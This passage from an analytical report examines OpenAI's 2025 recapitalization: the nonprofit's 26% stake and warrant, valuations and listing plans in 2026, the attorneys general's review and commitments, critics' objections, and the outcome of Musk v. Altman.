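A charity can probably do more good with its first $200 billion than with an extra $200 billion when it already has several trillion. This favors the nonprofit's equity stake, the surer holding, over its former claim on profits above the caps. But if AGI concentrated most of the world's wealth in a few companies, that former claim might have been one of the few ways for the public to share in it.

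Not For Private Gain proposed a sensible test in its November 2025 statement, which was whether the shares and warrant together came close to the expected value of the nonprofit's old interests under the financial projections OpenAI had shown its investors. It thought this unlikely, and said that anything less would be a loss for the public. It could not apply the test without the details of the caps and the full terms of the warrant. The $26.8 billion valuation in the tax filing now supplies part of the answer, but the caps and the projections are still missing.

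### Whether the warrant rewards speed

Not For Private Gain also warned that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when the public might need caution. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt an AI model's release. If a delay threatened the tenfold rise, the warrant could bias the committee's decision.

The worry is reasonable, but it is weaker if the price counts only at the end of the 15 years. A rise in 2030 would then earn the nonprofit nothing extra under the warrant unless it lasted until 2040, and a reckless release that damaged the company could eliminate the whole payment. The deadline still creates some pressure, since growth in 2042 would come too late. The warrant also gives the nonprofit some reason to gamble, because the payment grows as the price rises above the threshold, but the nonprofit owes nothing if the price collapses.

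The old residual claim had similar faults, since it too depended on very large profits and was worth less the later they came. The 26% stake should make the nonprofit somewhat more careful than the old claim did, because the nonprofit now loses money when OpenAI does moderately badly.

### Valuations and the planned share listing in 2026

OpenAI's valuation continued to rise after March. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had raised the first $11 billion of a new round of up to $30 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion rather than the $1.5 trillion it had originally sought. Within a week the amount raised had reached $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), which cites CNBC.

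OpenAI has not published an updated percentage for the nonprofit's stake since closing, when it was 26%. The stake is now probably between 21% and 23%. The lower figure is the "over $180 billion" that OpenAI said the stake was worth in February, divided by the final $852 billion valuation. The higher figure allows for investment that may not have arrived yet. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the nonprofit's shares would be worth roughly $260 billion to $290 billion, about twice their value in October 2025.

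The share price has only about doubled, because part of the rise in the company's valuation came from new money. For the warrant to pay anything, the price would have to reach about five times its current level by October 2040, which means growing 12% a year. That is a high rate to sustain for 14 years, but noticeably lower than the 16.6% a year required at the start.

A stock market listing could reveal the warrant's terms. According to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026), OpenAI announced in June that it had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies can have the commission review a draft in private but must publish it at least 15 days before they start marketing the shares to investors. OpenAI had not decided on timing and said "it may be a while".

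The filing does not appear to have become public by early December 2026. In September, The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported that Altman had ruled out a listing that year. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, quoted him as wanting to "get our feet under us" first.

Investors also need to know the number of warrant shares, because new shares for the nonprofit would dilute other shareholders. Rolfes complained in June that investors could not model this dilution, and expected the published filing to omit the number. That would be surprising, since a company selling shares to the public normally has to describe any warrants that could dilute the buyers.

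## What the attorneys general examined and required

Before OpenAI could safely close the exchange, it had to satisfy the elected attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, a formal decision to let a transaction involving a charity's assets go ahead, and Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI to the same effect.

### Why two states had a say

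Shareholders can sue if a company's directors sell something valuable too cheaply. A charity has no shareholders, so the law gives that role to the attorney general. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Jennings described herself as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity".

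Bonta's authority came from the nonprofit's presence in California. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI cites a state law that makes him responsible for protecting charitable assets, even when the charity was incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI might have contested this, but in its May 2025 letter to Bonta (OpenAI, 2025) it set aside arguments about the scope of his authority and about whether California or Delaware law applied. In the October memorandum, it agreed that the nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California".

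Either attorney general had the right to ask a court to block the recapitalization. Musk's right to sue was uncertain, but Garrison Lovely notes in Obsolete that the federal judge hearing his lawsuit had said she could stop the recapitalization if he had that right.

Critics wanted the attorneys general to go much further. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the California coalition behind the April 2025 petition valued the assets at stake at up to $300 billion. That was roughly the value of the whole company, so it must have included money that belonged to capped investors. The coalition wanted the assets transferred to independent charities and cited the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. Blue Cross eventually gave more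 than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

A lawsuit would have been slow, and the states might have lost. But it would probably have made some of the financial terms public, as Musk's trial later did.

### Delaware's review and its financial adviser

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit company. She hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis & Company to support Owen Lefkon, Delaware's director of fraud and consumer protection, in talks with OpenAI. Her spokesperson said that the state does not often intervene in this way and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals. These details come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit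 company*. The Markup (2025) reported that Bonta's office was also investigating and by January 2025 had asked OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit.

Jennings wanted the safety mission to come before the new company's financial interests, the nonprofit to keep control, and the exchange to be fair to the nonprofit, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology.

When Jennings announced her decision on 28 October 2025, she listed eight commitments from OpenAI. One gives the nonprofit access to the PBC's research, products and staff. The other seven are about the mission, control and safety, and none deals with the price. Moelis's job was to analyze the whole transaction, which must have involved estimating the value of the residual claim. Jennings did not include that estimate or Moelis's conclusions in the announcement. She did not explicitly say that the exchange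 was fair, although her decision implies that she found it acceptable.

The state's decision to hire its own bank, Moelis, still counts in the deal's favor, because OpenAI's advisers were working for a board that wanted the deal to close. Moelis was working for the official who represents the beneficiaries.

### What California accepted about the price

Bonta's memorandum is more explicit about money, but only in one clause of paragraph 22. There he agreed not to object, relying on OpenAI's information and representations and on the exchange being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit.

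That clause appears in a list of things Bonta was relying on, so the most natural reading is that OpenAI told him the exchange was fair and he accepted this. Paragraph 28 supports that reading, since it states that he is "expressly and solely relying" on OpenAI's information and representations. The clause is also loosely worded, because "fair or reasonable" requires the exchange to be only one of the two.

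"From a financial point of view" is a stock phrase from fairness opinions, the letters in which investment banks advise a board on a deal. A bank usually estimates a range of values for what its client gives up and another for what it receives, and calls the deal fair if the second compares well enough with the first. If a bank valued the residual claim at between $100 billion and $300 billion, it could call a payment of $150 billion fair even though the middle of its range was $200 billion, and a reader who saw only the word "fair" would learn neither number.

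A published valuation would also show its assumptions, including those about the total of the caps, how fast they grew, and the chance of enormous profits. No valuation of the claim appears to have become public since. The tax filing that emerged in December 2026 covers what the nonprofit now holds but doesn't value what it gave up.

Banks that write fairness opinions normally rely on the company's own figures, and in this case the reliance protects the state. Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having left out no material facts, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI had withheld the 20% annual growth in the caps, for example, or the profit forecasts it had shown investors, California would have a strong argument that its consent no longer held. There is no public evidence that OpenAI withheld either.

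### The commitments

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's memorandum contains 21 numbered commitments, most of which have a counterpart in Delaware's statement. Only the nonprofit may appoint the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit, must publish the OpenAI Charter as its guiding principles, and must report publicly on its progress at least once a year. Its directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and the committee's chair, initially the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent of its management. The PBC must provide the nonprofit with reasonable services and technology free of charge, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's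 board decides. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

None of these commitments limits what a shareholder can earn, and none gives the nonprofit a claim on profits above any level. California's memorandum does not mention the caps, the warrant or the 26% stake, and it contains no promise by OpenAI to keep the nonprofit's percentage from shrinking. The free services have some financial value but do not replace a share of the profits.

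The rule that directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security also does little to constrain financial decisions. Decisions about dividends, employees' shares or the price of new stock don't ordinarily raise such questions, so the PBC's directors can weigh shareholders' interests in making them, as the directors of any other PBC would.

### Governance terms and the financial exchange

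Lovely called the outcome "a relative win on governance" and "an enormous loss on the profit caps". On this reading, the states bargained hard over control and safety but accepted roughly the financial exchange OpenAI offered.

Neither office described the result as a trade of that kind. Jennings named financial fairness as one of her aims from the start, and said her office had spent months making sure that the nonprofit's interests "were well represented". Moelis may have judged the shares and the warrant a good price, in which case the states had no reason to demand more. The states may also have improved the financial terms in private. But when officials described what they had won, they talked about governance. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got", a remark quoted by Not For Private Gain. The public record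 fits Lovely's reading best, but it does not establish what happened in the negotiations.

Control also affected how much OpenAI owed the nonprofit. Buyers generally pay extra for control of a company, and Lovely reports that Zvi valued control of OpenAI at 20% to 40% of the business. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have lost control and could have demanded payment for it. After the states helped persuade OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in charge, OpenAI could argue that it owed compensation only for the nonprofit's residual claim. So the financial exchange looks worse for the nonprofit if the control it kept is weaker than what it had before.

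In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal but a significant downgrade from the 2019 structure, in which the nonprofit had management-level control of the business. Other shareholders can now also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At closing, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The group argued that if those directors put the company first, the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove PBC directors would mean very little.

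The group was more hopeful about the attorneys general. They have less of the business to supervise than before because the nonprofit controls less of it, but they now have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings where they can ask questions. The group thought this might lead to more oversight in practice. It urged the attorneys general not to rely only on OpenAI's word that it was complying.

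Lovely offers a political explanation. Legal experts had repeatedly told him that OpenAI should have to prove the change would advance its mission, but two elected officials made the decision while dealing with a very powerful company. OpenAI executives had reportedly suggested that the company might leave California if it did not get its way, although Altman said he had assured Bonta that it would not threaten to leave if sued. The first commitment in Bonta's memorandum is to keep both headquarters in the state, and the preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue, so California clearly valued having OpenAI there. Whether that made Bonta more willing to accept the price is unknown.

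### Whether a larger stake would have helped

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, thought the nonprofit's lack of independence was a bigger problem than the size of its stake. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, called the nonprofit "little more than a rubber stamp" for the business in the group's September 2025 *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*. He argued that if the business in effect controls the nonprofit, shares given to the nonprofit will serve the business. He added that a larger stake could make things worse, because the company would then answer mainly to a shareholder it dominates. He asked the attorneys general to reject the plan or, failing that, to send the payment to new, independent charities.

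Weissman also doubted that the $100 billion OpenAI had just announced was enough. He proposed estimating what OpenAI would be worth with the caps still in place and subtracting that from $500 billion. He thought the company should pay at least the difference. This calculation is useful, but the result is probably closer to an upper limit on the residual claim's value, because it would include the discount for an unfamiliar structure.

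His main objection is harder to answer. After the decision, he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit." The nonprofit's board tried to do so in November 2023, when it fired Altman, but he soon returned and most of the directors who had removed him left. All but one of the directors who accepted the exchange for the nonprofit were also about to serve on the board of the company on the other side of it, which is a good reason to want a published outside valuation.

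The attorneys general defend their position by pointing to duties they can enforce. The nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to the mission, and those who serve on both boards must take annual training on the difference between the two roles. Within a year of closing, at least two of the directors, including Kolter, had to serve on the nonprofit's board alone. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". These are real powers, but two separate directors could not outvote the rest of a board that had nine members at closing. Jennings did not explain in her announcement why the shares should go to the existing nonprofit rather than an independent charity.

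### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, took the dispute to court himself. He had asked Bonta for relator status, which would have let him sue on California's behalf. According to Tong, in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, Bonta's office refused, saying it did not see how Musk's action served the public interest. OpenAI promptly told the judge about the refusal in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

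That left Musk with his own claims. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. Fortune (2026) reported that he asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026).

Under cross-examination, Musk said the height of the caps mattered to him because with a "super high" cap, OpenAI is "really a for-profit at that point", Fortune reported. This fit poorly with the timing of his lawsuit, since OpenAI had announced caps of 100 times the investment in 2019 and he sued in 2024.

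On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that both of Musk's claims were filed too late. They never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding, according to The Decoder (2026).

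The verdict in Musk's lawsuit doesn't settle whether the 2025 exchange was fair. Michigan Public explains that the jurors thought Musk had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued, which means before August 2021. The recapitalization closed more than four years after that date, so it can't have been that conduct.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that the court will consider only a narrow legal point, perhaps when a reasonable plaintiff should have realized that OpenAI had changed. If Musk won on that point, there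 would probably be further proceedings on his original claims, in which the price the nonprofit accepted in 2025 would be at most a side issue.
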